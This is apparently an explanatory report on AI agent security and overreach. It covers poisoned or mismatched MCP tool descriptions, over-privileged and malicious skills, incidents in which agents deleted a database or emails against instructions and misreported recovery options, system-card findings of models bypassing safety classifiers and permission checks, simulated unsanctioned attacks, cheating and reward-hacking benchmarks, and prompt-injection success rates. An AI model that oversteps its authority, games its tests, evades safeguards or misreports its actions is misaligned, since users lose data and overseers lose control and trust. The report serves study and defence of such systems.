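*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identifies six suspicious tool descriptions on mcp.so, a public list of MCP servers. One included an instruction for the model to call a second tool, which marks an email as handled, after finishing its current task. This might have been a convenience, but it let one tool's description trigger another tool. When someone deliberately plants instructions in a description, security researchers call it tool poisoning.

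A publisher can change what an assistant does by editing a sentence without touching the code, and a reviewer who checks only the code would miss the change.

### Descriptions that are vague or wrong

In a master's thesis at the University of Queensland, *Security study based on the Chatgpt plugin system*, Ren (2024) collected basic information on 1,033 plugins and could read the manifests of 373. Of these, 69 had inconsistencies. The names did not match in 34, the legal link was wrong in 27, and the descriptions differed in eight. One developer, MixerBox, used the same manifest for 17 plugins, including a calculator, a calendar and a PDF reader, so ChatGPT could easily have called the wrong one.

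Ren compared parts of the manifest with one another and did not test whether each plugin did what its developer had described. The 69 cases are therefore evidence of careless labelling, though in a few of them developers had put an "A" before a plugin's name to move it up an alphabetical list. Ren also sent requests to the plugins' servers without going through ChatGPT, and 173 returned valid data. Of those, 141 required no login token, which is a serious fault in a plugin that holds private data but may be normal for one that looks up public information.

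*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the descriptions and code of 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. For each tool, the researchers' software gathered the description and the relevant code, then asked a language model whether the two matched and whether they conflicted. If the answers disagreed, the model compared the reasons for each and made a final decision.

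On 400 tools that people had also checked by hand, asking only whether the description matched found 47% of the real mismatches. Asking only about conflicts found all of them, but about a fifth of the alarms were false. Asking both questions found 97%, and 4% of the alarms were false.

In the full set, Shi and colleagues found mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 775 servers (35%) had at least one. Another 2,170 tools had no description, perhaps often because the developer did not realise that the software built descriptions from comments in the code. In the hand check, eight of the 200 mismatches were false alarms, and five of the 200 tools that had passed were really mismatches. If those rates hold for the full set, the true number of mismatches is nearer 2,200, though an estimate based on five missed cases is rough.

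The most common mismatch, at 35%, was overclaiming, where the developer described something the code could not do. For example, one developer described a tool as giving local weather forecasts, but it looked up exchange rates. Overclaiming usually only wastes the user's time. About a quarter of the mismatches were undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data out.

Some of the individual cases contradict the kinds of scope claim that matter most to a buyer:

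| What the developer wrote | What the code did | Claim that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Converts a local PDF to text | Uploaded the PDF to an outside service | Destination |
| Asks for explicit approval before placing an order on an exchange | Placed the order without asking | Permission |
| Runs database queries "safely" | Ran any command and saved the changes | Capability |
| Echoes a message | Added a secret key to the reply | Data |

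Shi and colleagues did not try to establish why each mismatch existed. The missing approval step could be a trap or a feature the developer had planned but never built. Developers also change code and forget to update the description. Just 8% of servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches, and a server with several faulty tools tended to repeat one kind of fault. This looks more like the habits of particular developers than widespread attacks.

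A description can also be too vague to be false. One tool's full description was "Process some data", though the tool only inserted a number and a name into a fixed sentence. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), an assessment of 10,831 MCP servers, counts 3,572 confusing descriptions of what a tool does and 7,894 cases of repeated tool names. When two tools share a name and neither has a clear description, the model's choice between them is more or less arbitrary. An outsider could not show that the publisher of a vaguely described tool had broken a promise, because the publisher promised almost nothing.

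### More access than the task needs

A plugin can match its description and still receive far more data than its user expects. Iqbal and colleagues examined 268 plugins from OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023, plus a few later ones. They read the manifests and specifications, then installed and tested the plugins that looked risky. They found 35 that could harvest user data, 27 that could help someone take over a user's account on another service, and 37 that could manipulate users. The researchers did not claim that anyone had misused these capabilities, and they said that bugs, poor practice or the design of the plugin system might explain what they saw.

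PDF Exporter turned a ChatGPT conversation into a PDF, so it needed the conversation. When the researchers tried it, the text it received included a server password they had typed earlier. The developer stated in the privacy policy that the plugin did not collect, store or share personal information, but nothing in the plugin's specification removed such information before ChatGPT sent it. A user who asked for a PDF would probably not have realized that the request could send a password to a third party.

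Ren found that nearly half of the plugins using OAuth had a blank or unexplained list of requested permissions. Others requested every permission the service allowed.

OpenAI told Iqbal and colleagues that the issues they reported posed no security risk to its platform. The researchers replied that users and plugins were at risk as well. In a 2024 follow-up on custom GPTs, *Data Exposure from LLM Apps*, Iqbal and three other researchers found that the outside services connected to GPTs collected many kinds of personal data, including passwords, which OpenAI's rules prohibited. Only 5.8% of those services clearly disclosed what they collected.

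Whether access is excessive often depends on the user's request. Sending a report to a colleague is fine if the user asked for that, but alarming if the user only wanted to read it. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that judges each action against the particular request. One of the paper's examples is a real skill called "deep-work", whose stated purpose is to record a person's working sessions on their own computer and chart them. Its instructions also told the agent to send the chart to someone on the messaging service Telegram, and to collect details of the computer, its network settings and its command history so they could be sent out.

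SkillScope first maps every action a skill might take, in both its written instructions and its scripts. A language model compares each action with the skill's stated purpose and flags doubtful ones. SkillScope then generates requests that would lead the agent to those actions and runs the skill twice for each request, once as published and once with the doubtful action removed. An action counts as over-privileged if the request did not authorise it, or if the agent could complete the task just as well without it. A language model makes both judgements from records of the two runs.

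The researchers collected 110,046 skills from public marketplaces, including ClawHub, which serves users of the open-source agent OpenClaw. After they removed duplicates and broken packages, 68,312 remained. SkillScope found at least one doubtful action in 8,328 of these and confirmed over-privilege in 6,590, or 9.6% of the remaining skills. The written instructions were at least partly responsible in 5,541 of the confirmed cases. Scripts played a part in only 1,498, so a review that concentrates on code would miss most of the over-privileged skills.

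The reliability of the 9.6% figure depends on SkillScope's error rates. On 200 hand-labelled skills, it correctly flagged 95 of the 100 over-privileged ones and wrongly flagged six of the 100 clean ones. Clean skills are much more common in a marketplace than in this test, so if SkillScope also wrongly flagged 6% of the clean skills there, more than half of its 6,590 findings would be mistakes.

A second check suggests that SkillScope did much better than that. Reviewers examined 300 of the flagged skills and confirmed 282. The clean skills in the first test may have been unusually hard to judge, because the researchers had chosen the test set to cover activities such as network access and running commands. But the second check was less independent than the first, because the reviewers worked from evidence and explanations that SkillScope had prepared, which may have made them more likely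 to agree. The true share is still probably not far below 9.6%.

The definition is also strict, since one unnecessary action in response to one invented request is enough to count a skill as over-privileged, even if the action does little harm. Wu and colleagues deliberately counted malicious and careless publishers together, so the figure is not a rate of malware. Even "deep-work" may have been either an attempt to spy on users or a personal setup published without removing the parts that sent data back to its author.

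SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that it performs a doubtful action only when the user's request calls for it. It adds a condition to the skill's instructions and, where necessary, splits a script into separate parts for different tasks. When the researchers deleted the doubtful actions instead, the agent could complete only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks. With the conditions in place, it completed all 249, and the number of times a skill overstepped a request fell from 472 to 54.

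Most of this improvement held when the skills ran in four commercial programming agents, including Claude Code and Cursor. But 13 of the 95 skills still overstepped after the rewrite. Wu and colleagues explain that the agent sometimes overlooked a condition among the surrounding text, which is also a weakness of system prompts, and that SkillScope did not always separate the scripts cleanly.

### What a "read-only" label is worth

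MCP lets publishers attach standard labels to a tool as well as a free-form description. A publisher can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or able to reach outside systems. An application might let a tool marked read-only run without an approval prompt.

The Model Context Protocol specification requires applications to treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and it states that the protocol cannot enforce its own safety principles. A tool's publisher writes its label, so a malicious publisher can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. In a March 2026 blog post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project made the same point and called every label a "hint". The post recommends network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data.

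The labels' most useful effect is to let an application skip a prompt, which is also what a dishonest publisher would want. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how an application could use such a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". The project compromised by letting each application decide how much weight to give a label. It also told applications to assume that an unlabelled tool may be destructive and may reach outside systems.

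The exception for trusted servers is broad in practice because, according to the blog post, most applications treat every server a user installs as trusted. They therefore accept all of a server's labels even if the user installed it just to try it out.

Many publishers don't use the labels. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found them on only 325 of 1,856 tools, and security guidance in just 7% of tool descriptions. Applications often ignore the labels too. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 open-source applications and developer toolkits and found that in 39 of them a "destructive" label made no difference by default, because the software asked for confirmation on either every call or none.

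Some labels are also wrong. Yao and colleagues found that if every application asked for approval unless a label called the tool safe, about 5% of the destructive tools in their main sample would still run without approval. These tools had no confirmation step of their own, and their publishers had marked them as read-only or non-destructive. The researchers defined "destructive" broadly enough to include sending a message, so some of these publishers may have understood the word differently.

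Even an accurate read-only label means only that a tool cannot alter anything, much as the GET restriction limited only what ChatGPT's browser could alter. The blog post points out that a label on an email search tool doesn't show which other tools the assistant has.

### Malicious packages and store review

A server that a user had good reason to trust may also change later. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that the protocol has no built-in way to check that a tool's description or behaviour has stayed the same since the user approved it.

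The postmark-mcp package let an assistant send email through Postmark, a service that had not published the package. In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that the package had begun sending a hidden copy of every message to an address its developer controlled. The previous 15 versions had worked as described, so a user could have carefully inspected one of them, reasonably approved it, and still had their email copied after an update.

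In February 2026 Koi Security checked the 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious. Most of these posed as useful tools and told users to first install an extra program, which was malware. Publishers needed little more than a GitHub account to upload a skill. OpenClaw responded by having a malware-scanning service check uploads.

Unlike most of the faults in the larger studies, the 341 malicious skills were meant to do harm. It would therefore be wrong to add them to SkillScope's 6,590, or to count all 1,907 mismatched MCP tools as attacks.

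OpenAI's plugin store had a review process, with rules about logins, confirmation and content. Plugins that acted for a user were supposed to use OAuth so that the user would not have to hand over a password. But Iqbal and colleagues found ChatSSHPlug in the store, a plugin for managing remote computers that asked users for their password or private key. OpenAI had also accepted AMZPRO and Chat with Code, the plugin that could make private code public. The researchers could study only accepted plugins, so they could not tell how many bad ones OpenAI had rejected.

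OpenAI also said it would remove plugins that changed after approval. But developers ran the plugins on their own servers, where they could change the code without resubmitting it. Iqbal and colleagues suggested that OpenAI host the code, as phone app stores do, so it could review each update. This might have caught a change like the one in postmark-mcp, if someone had read the new version.

Automatic scanners can check many more packages than people can, but their results vary widely. Wu and colleagues ran six of them on their 200 labelled skills. The best caught 86 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged 12 clean ones. The worst caught 14 and wrongly flagged 32. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of these scanners look for malicious skills rather than unnecessary access. A store that relies on them could still remove many malicious skills, but it would have little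 reason to flag a skill like PDF Exporter, which did the job its users asked for but also received their passwords.

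## Do assistants stay within their task when nobody attacks them?

An assistant can do damage even when no plugin is malicious or inaccurately described. Overreach happens when an assistant does more than its task or permission allows, such as deleting, sending or opening something it should have left alone. No attacker is involved: the user is honest and, unlike in prompt injection, the files and web pages are harmless. The GitHub issue that ChatGPT posted unasked in 2023 was an early example. Copilot's summaries of confidential emails also involved no attacker, but Microsoft traced those to an error in ordinary code, whereas overreach more often begins with an action the model chose.

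*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that exceed their authorisation "simply because additional access appears useful" and can expose private data by doing so. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, points out that an agent can also leak sensitive information while handling an innocent request, although most earlier research on leaks assumed an attacker.

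### A database and an inbox

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent deleted the live production database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, during his 12-day coding experiment. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nobody was supposed to change the working software. He had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025).

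The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data with a rollback. Fortune (2025) reported that this was wrong and that he recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He offered a refund and, NDTV reported, promised an investigation. Replit also began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and announced a planning-only mode for the agent.

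The separation is the most important of these changes because, unlike Lemkin's freeze, it does not depend on the agent obeying an instruction. An agent working on the development copy cannot reach the live data. It could still wreck that copy, but the copy should be much easier to replace.

Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's own explanation. Tom's Hardware reported that when Lemkin asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it answered that it had "panicked instead of thinking". This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain a disaster will write a plausible explanation whether or not it has any record of what went wrong. Breunig (2026) argues in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that a model's apology "isn't evidence of anything". The agent's false statement about the rollback is also a good reason to check its other statements.

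In the second case, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had been using OpenClaw to sort a small test inbox. In February 2026 she connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to." It started deleting emails anyway. Willison reproduces the messages she sent from her phone to stop it, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03 p.m. She had to run to the computer that hosted the agent.

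Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a conversation grows too long, the surrounding software replaces older parts with a summary. Her main inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she said the agent lost her original instruction in the process. That explains why the agent began deleting, but not why it continued after she told it to stop, since those messages were new.

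Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly (2026) reported more than 200 deleted emails. Fortune (2026) quoted a speaker at Mobile World Congress, an industry conference, as saying the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails. The accounts all go back to Yue's own posts, and they agree on what the instruction was and that the agent didn't follow it.

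To make suggestions, OpenClaw needed permission to read Yue's mail but not to delete it. Her instruction was the only safeguard against deletion, and it seemed sufficient because OpenClaw had behaved well on the test inbox for weeks.

### What users report

Many less dramatic cases never reach the news. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, taken from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model labelled 1,566 reports (43.4%) as overeagerness, 622 (17.2%) as destructive actions and 237 (6.6%) as unauthorised access, and a report could receive more than one label.

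The compilers describe these as unverified reports. Nobody knows how many sessions went well, so the collection cannot show how often agents overreach, but it does give a rough idea of the harm. About 79% of the reports described no real damage or a recoverable loss, and 121 (3.4%) described irreversible or critical harm. The true share of severe cases may be lower, because people are more likely to complain publicly about a lost database than about an unwanted extra file.

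### What developers measure

In the system card it published with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model was less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic had caught the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started other agents with permission checks switched off. Anthropic said these actions were meant to complete the user's task and made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions.

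A completion is one model response, and a long task can involve hundreds, so the share of tasks affected could be much higher than 0.01%. The figure also leaves out anything the monitoring missed. It is still useful because it comes from real work, where a model is less likely to behave as if it were being tested.

Models that suspect they are being tested are a growing problem for staged tests. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found that its newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse.

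OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra depend heavily on the choice of test. In July 2026, the company's test agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, which was not a failure of a product claim. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model would exceed its intended scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and that GPT-6 Astra never did. In realistic browsing and office work, OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or take excessive access.

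The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a different result. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra, when asked only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had. Among other things, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. Another language model simulated everything Astra acted on, so no real system was at risk. AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such activity, so the results describe what the model attempts rather than what a customer would see.

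Both results can be correct because the scenarios were different. OpenAI designed its test around a failure it already knew about and had good reason to fix. A score of 0% on that test is good news about that failure, but AISI found that the good result did not extend to a fairly similar situation.

### Is cheating the same as overreach?

The widest public comparison of models measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, which is slightly different from whether they stay within their task. It is part of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The test covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. The table shows some of the results, including those reported by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

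| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little. The error range for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself.

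Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Only crossing a boundary is clearly overreach. An agent that edits a scoring file it has permission to edit has cheated but stayed within its scope. Yue's agent exceeded its scope without cheating. It had no score to inflate, and it deleted the emails openly.

An agent can go outside its task by taking a shortcut. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. An office assistant asked to tidy a shared folder could easily do the same. Gray Swan publishes results for each of its environments, so a buyer worried about scope can look at cases like this one separately from the overall score.

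AISI defines cheating as taking any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the task's goal, which is closer to overreach. On its cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Models often did not admit it when questioned afterwards.

### Why agents go too far

Users seldom say what is off limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes that an agent must therefore work out its scope from context, and may take an action that makes sense for the goal but that the user never approved. Ordinary business software has exact lists of who may open what, but an agent gets much of its authority from instructions in ordinary language, which *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) calls "inherently ambiguous and context-dependent".

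Clearer instructions help assistants stay within their task but don't guarantee it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of 23 cybersecurity tasks under three versions of the prompt. The strictest version listed the prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still cheated under the strictest prompt, and four sometimes cheated more after a warning. Some of the cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. Security tasks may lead to this more often than office work does, but Lemkin and Yue had also given clear instructions.

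Training is another likely cause. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, so if a shortcut scores as well as honest work, training can reinforce the shortcut. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers have to design training tasks carefully to avoid this. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The technology blog Noqta reports that DeepSeek-V3 took them about 0.6% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model trained heavily with reinforcement learning, took them 13.9% of the time. The difference is consistent with this explanation, but one pair of models is not enough to prove it.

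Misunderstanding does not seem to be the whole problem either. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that models cheated on tasks even though, when asked, they showed they knew users would not want it.

An assistant can also drift outside its limits during a long task even when no text has been lost. *Beyond Automation* (2026) studied people using language models for penetration testing, in which a client authorises testers to attack specified systems to find weaknesses. In one session, the model was supposed to check two authorised internal networks but found a third and tested it too. In another, it suggested an out-of-scope network, which the participant selected. The model later noted that the network was not on the original list but continued, citing the participant's choice.

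The participant shares the blame for that. But a tester cannot normally widen a client's permission by picking an option from a list, and the model could see both the list and the choice. Similarly, a user who clicks "yes" to an office assistant's suggestion could approve more than they have the right to.

Finally, an agent can overreach only as far as its permissions allow. *OverAct* (2026) compared the tools an agent called with the minimum needed for the request. Giving the agent an exact list of permitted tools greatly reduced the excess without lowering the share of tasks it completed. *OverAct* treats this as an ideal case because the researchers already knew which tools each task required. A real product would have to work that out from the request before setting permissions.

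### Some users want initiative

People often use agents because they don't want to spell out every step. In Yan's experiment, most participants who saw every prompt let the assistant call the airport even though they hadn't asked it to. An agent that did only what people literally asked would annoy many of them.

*OverAct* separates what a user's words authorise from what that user would prefer. Suppose someone asks a banking agent to "check my balance" and it also opens the list of recent payments. The extra step goes beyond the request, even if the customer is glad to hear about an odd charge. The researchers measure only whether an agent goes beyond what the words authorise, and they accept that users may not mind the extra actions or be harmed by them. The scores are therefore better suited to comparing agents than to counting how many users an agent has wronged.

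Each of the 648 test cases in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* has a permitted route that takes more effort and a tempting but unauthorised shortcut. Because the task never requires the shortcut, the tests separate useful persistence from avoidable overreach, at least where the permitted route is known in advance. *Overeager Coding Agents* warns that when a test's prompt states the limits, an agent can simply match its actions against the text. Such a test may miss the more common situation where the user leaves the limits unsaid.

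Some products try to set an agent's limits by the consequences of its choices. When a decision might change the outcome, OpenAI's programming agent Codex can ask the user and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. According to the developer site Tenten, if no answer comes, Codex may fill routine gaps with reasonable assumptions, but it waits on consequential choices. Under that rule, an agent could sort Yue's emails into suggested groups while she was away but would have to wait before deleting any.

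The rule depends on the software recognising which choices are consequential, and too much caution can also cause problems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse or unauthorised behaviour. Such a mistake could slow, pause or stop a long task unrelated to security.

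## How far have better models and filters reduced the failures?

Newer models resist prompt injection better than older ones in most of the tests that developers publish. Those tests report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, so they don't measure overreach like that of Yue's agent. Some of the rates fell a lot during 2026, but they can rise sharply when a tester uses a better attacker.

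Developers usually publish these results in a system card, a safety report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic released one for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released one for GPT-6 Astra two days later. Both companies released newer models in November, so the September figures are for models that are one version old.

### Old attacks on new models

Gray Swan holds public competitions in which people write prompt injections against leading models. It keeps the attacks that worked on several models and replays them against newer ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results for 1,804 such attacks across 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer through its screen. An attack counted as successful only if it did serious harm, such as stealing private data or making a payment the user never intended. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System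 Card* (2026) uses a nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks.

| Model | Chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison scored between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 failed 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. It was weakest when operating a computer through the screen, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 4.1% of cases.

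The Gemini figure comes from a competitor, although Gray Swan ran the test. Google's model card for the earlier Gemini 3 gave no rate for prompt injection, according to VentureBeat. The comparison is also a little uneven, because Anthropic switched off its protections against prompt injection but left its misuse classifiers on, and it did not know what protections the other companies' models had.

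The attackers wrote these attacks earlier, for other models, so they could not adapt them to Fable 5.1. Models that were targets in a competition usually do worse on the resulting benchmark because people tailored attacks to them, so Anthropic leaves those models out of its comparison. The 1.0% therefore measures how well old attacks carry over to Fable 5.1. A competition aimed at Fable 5.1 would probably find more attacks that work.

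OpenAI also runs its own test, with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Astra failed to resist 0.21% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, down from 3.77% for the previous model, which is about an 18-fold reduction. On Gray Swan's attacks, the improvement between the same two models was only about threefold. The two tests measure slightly different things, but OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so Astra had in effect been trained for OpenAI's test.

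A customer's exposure also depends on which model answers. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks in October. Its 2.87% failure rate is more than ten times Astra's.

The choice of test can affect the failure rate more than the choice of model. OpenAI built a simulated message board with notes encouraging agents to misbehave, for instance by disclosing private information, and repeatedly revised it to provoke more of this behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the notes 52% of the time, although only 3.77% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks had succeeded against it. Astra read the board in some runs but never followed the notes.

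### A stronger attacker

Anthropic also tests coding and computer use with Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through practice. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the latest models, with 200 attempts per scenario. It later built a stronger version, with longer training and more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 scenarios.

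| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with injection filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

The earlier attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of all attempts and the stronger one in 90.93%, though the model and the tasks were the same. Among models that reason before they answer, Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much less safe against the stronger one.

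Anthropic calls the stronger test "highly permissive" and does not expect real attackers to do so well, because they usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking and every failed attempt increases the chance that somebody notices. That objection is fair for a company's private agent but weaker for a product on general sale, because an attacker can open an account and practise on it without any victim seeing. Nassi and colleagues developed their Gemini attacks on their own accounts.

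Researchers had warned about weak test attackers before. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes Google DeepMind's 2025 tests of Gemini 2.5 with adaptive attacks. SecurityBrief US reports that simple defences did well against basic attacks in those tests but less well once the attacks adapted. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that "weak attacks do little to inform us" about how exposed a system is. In October 2025, *The attacker moves second* (Nasr et al., 2025) showed that stronger, adaptive attacks could defeat published defences. Anthropic cites that study when it warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

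Google also trained Gemini on attacks generated by an automated tool. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that this significantly lowered the attack success rate without much effect on ordinary tasks. The adaptive tests show that how much training helps depends on the attacker.

### How to read an attack success rate

Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of working each time, and that one attempt has no effect on the next. The chance that a given attempt fails is 0.99. The chance that 100 attempts in a row all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 0.99^100, which is about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

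1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

This is why any published rate should be reported with the number of attempts. Even a 1% rate is risky when an attacker can easily send 100 emails.

Real attempts are not independent, though, and Anthropic's results show how far off the formula can be. The earlier Shade attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts on Fable 5.1. If every attempt independently had that chance of success, fewer than one scenario in 200 million would withstand 200 attempts. Nine of the 40 scenarios withstood all 200, presumably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others.

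Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern in February 2026. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on the model while it controlled a computer screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, though success would have been virtually certain if the attempts had been independent.

An average of 1% could mean that every task has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, or that one task in 100 fails every time and the other 99 never do. If an attacker makes 100 attempts on a task picked at random, the chance of at least one success is 63% in the first situation and 1% in the second. The second would be better for most users, but an attacker who discovers the weak task can succeed whenever somebody performs it and, as Anthropic points out, can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

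Attackers learn from their failures, so a later attempt may be more likely to work than the first. Vendors may also block an attack after somebody reports it. A success rate measured on a fixed set of attacks captures neither effect.

For these reasons, it helps to know both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Anthropic publishes both for its Shade tests. OpenAI's GPT-Red result is an average over attempts, so it does not show whether the remaining failures, 0.21% of attempts, are spread across many tasks or concentrated in a few that fail reliably. Either way, the percentage is not the probability of a real breach, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes of the same test.

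Rates from different companies are even harder to compare. VentureBeat gives the example of OpenAI's score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's 31.5% attack success rate. OpenAI's number is the share of known attacks that the model resisted in one setting, while Anthropic's is the share of attacks that succeeded in 129 browser environments when the attacker adapted as it went. GPT-5.5 also scored lower than an earlier model, which got 0.998, so newer models don't always do better.

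### What the filters add

Anthropic's injection filter inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Against the stronger Shade attacker, it cut the share of attempts that succeeded on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. But it helped little when the attacker could keep trying. Within 200 attempts, the attacker still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the filter.

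Another of Anthropic's filters seems to have made Fable 5.1 easier to attack. When a classifier detects possible cybersecurity misuse, Anthropic's software passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger Shade test, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't quite prove that Fable 5.1 would resist every attack on its own, because the classifier had diverted the requests that looked most like hacking, and those may have contained the most effective attacks. Anthropic rightly includes the older model's answers in its figures, because its customers receive them too. It says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

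The results for operating a computer screen are better. Shade practised directly on 14 scenarios, and two of its 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded (0.07%), each in a different scenario. The February figures for Opus 4.6 correspond to successful attacks in 11 of 14 scenarios, or eight with safeguards. If Anthropic used the same scenarios, the drop to two seven months later is a large improvement. The injection filter did not contribute to it, because the success rate was the same without the filter.

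Such numbers may not hold for long. In February's coding test, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts without any safeguards. By September, a stronger attacker could break all 40 coding scenarios for Opus 5, a newer model, even with the filter on.

For browsing, Anthropic tested 110 environments with ten attempts in each. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 2.64% of the time without safeguards and never with auto mode, which combines the injection filter with the classifier that checks outgoing actions. By a common rule of thumb, something that never happens in *n* independent trials could still plausibly have a true rate as high as 3/*n*. The ten attempts in each environment are probably related, so 110 is a safer value for *n* than 1,100. With auto mode, attacks could therefore plausibly succeed in up to about 2.7% of similar environments.

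That limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. Anthropic's testers had developed them against Claude Opus 4.7, so the result does not show what would happen if somebody developed attacks against auto mode itself. Fable 5, with the same safeguards, failed once.

### What the incident record can show

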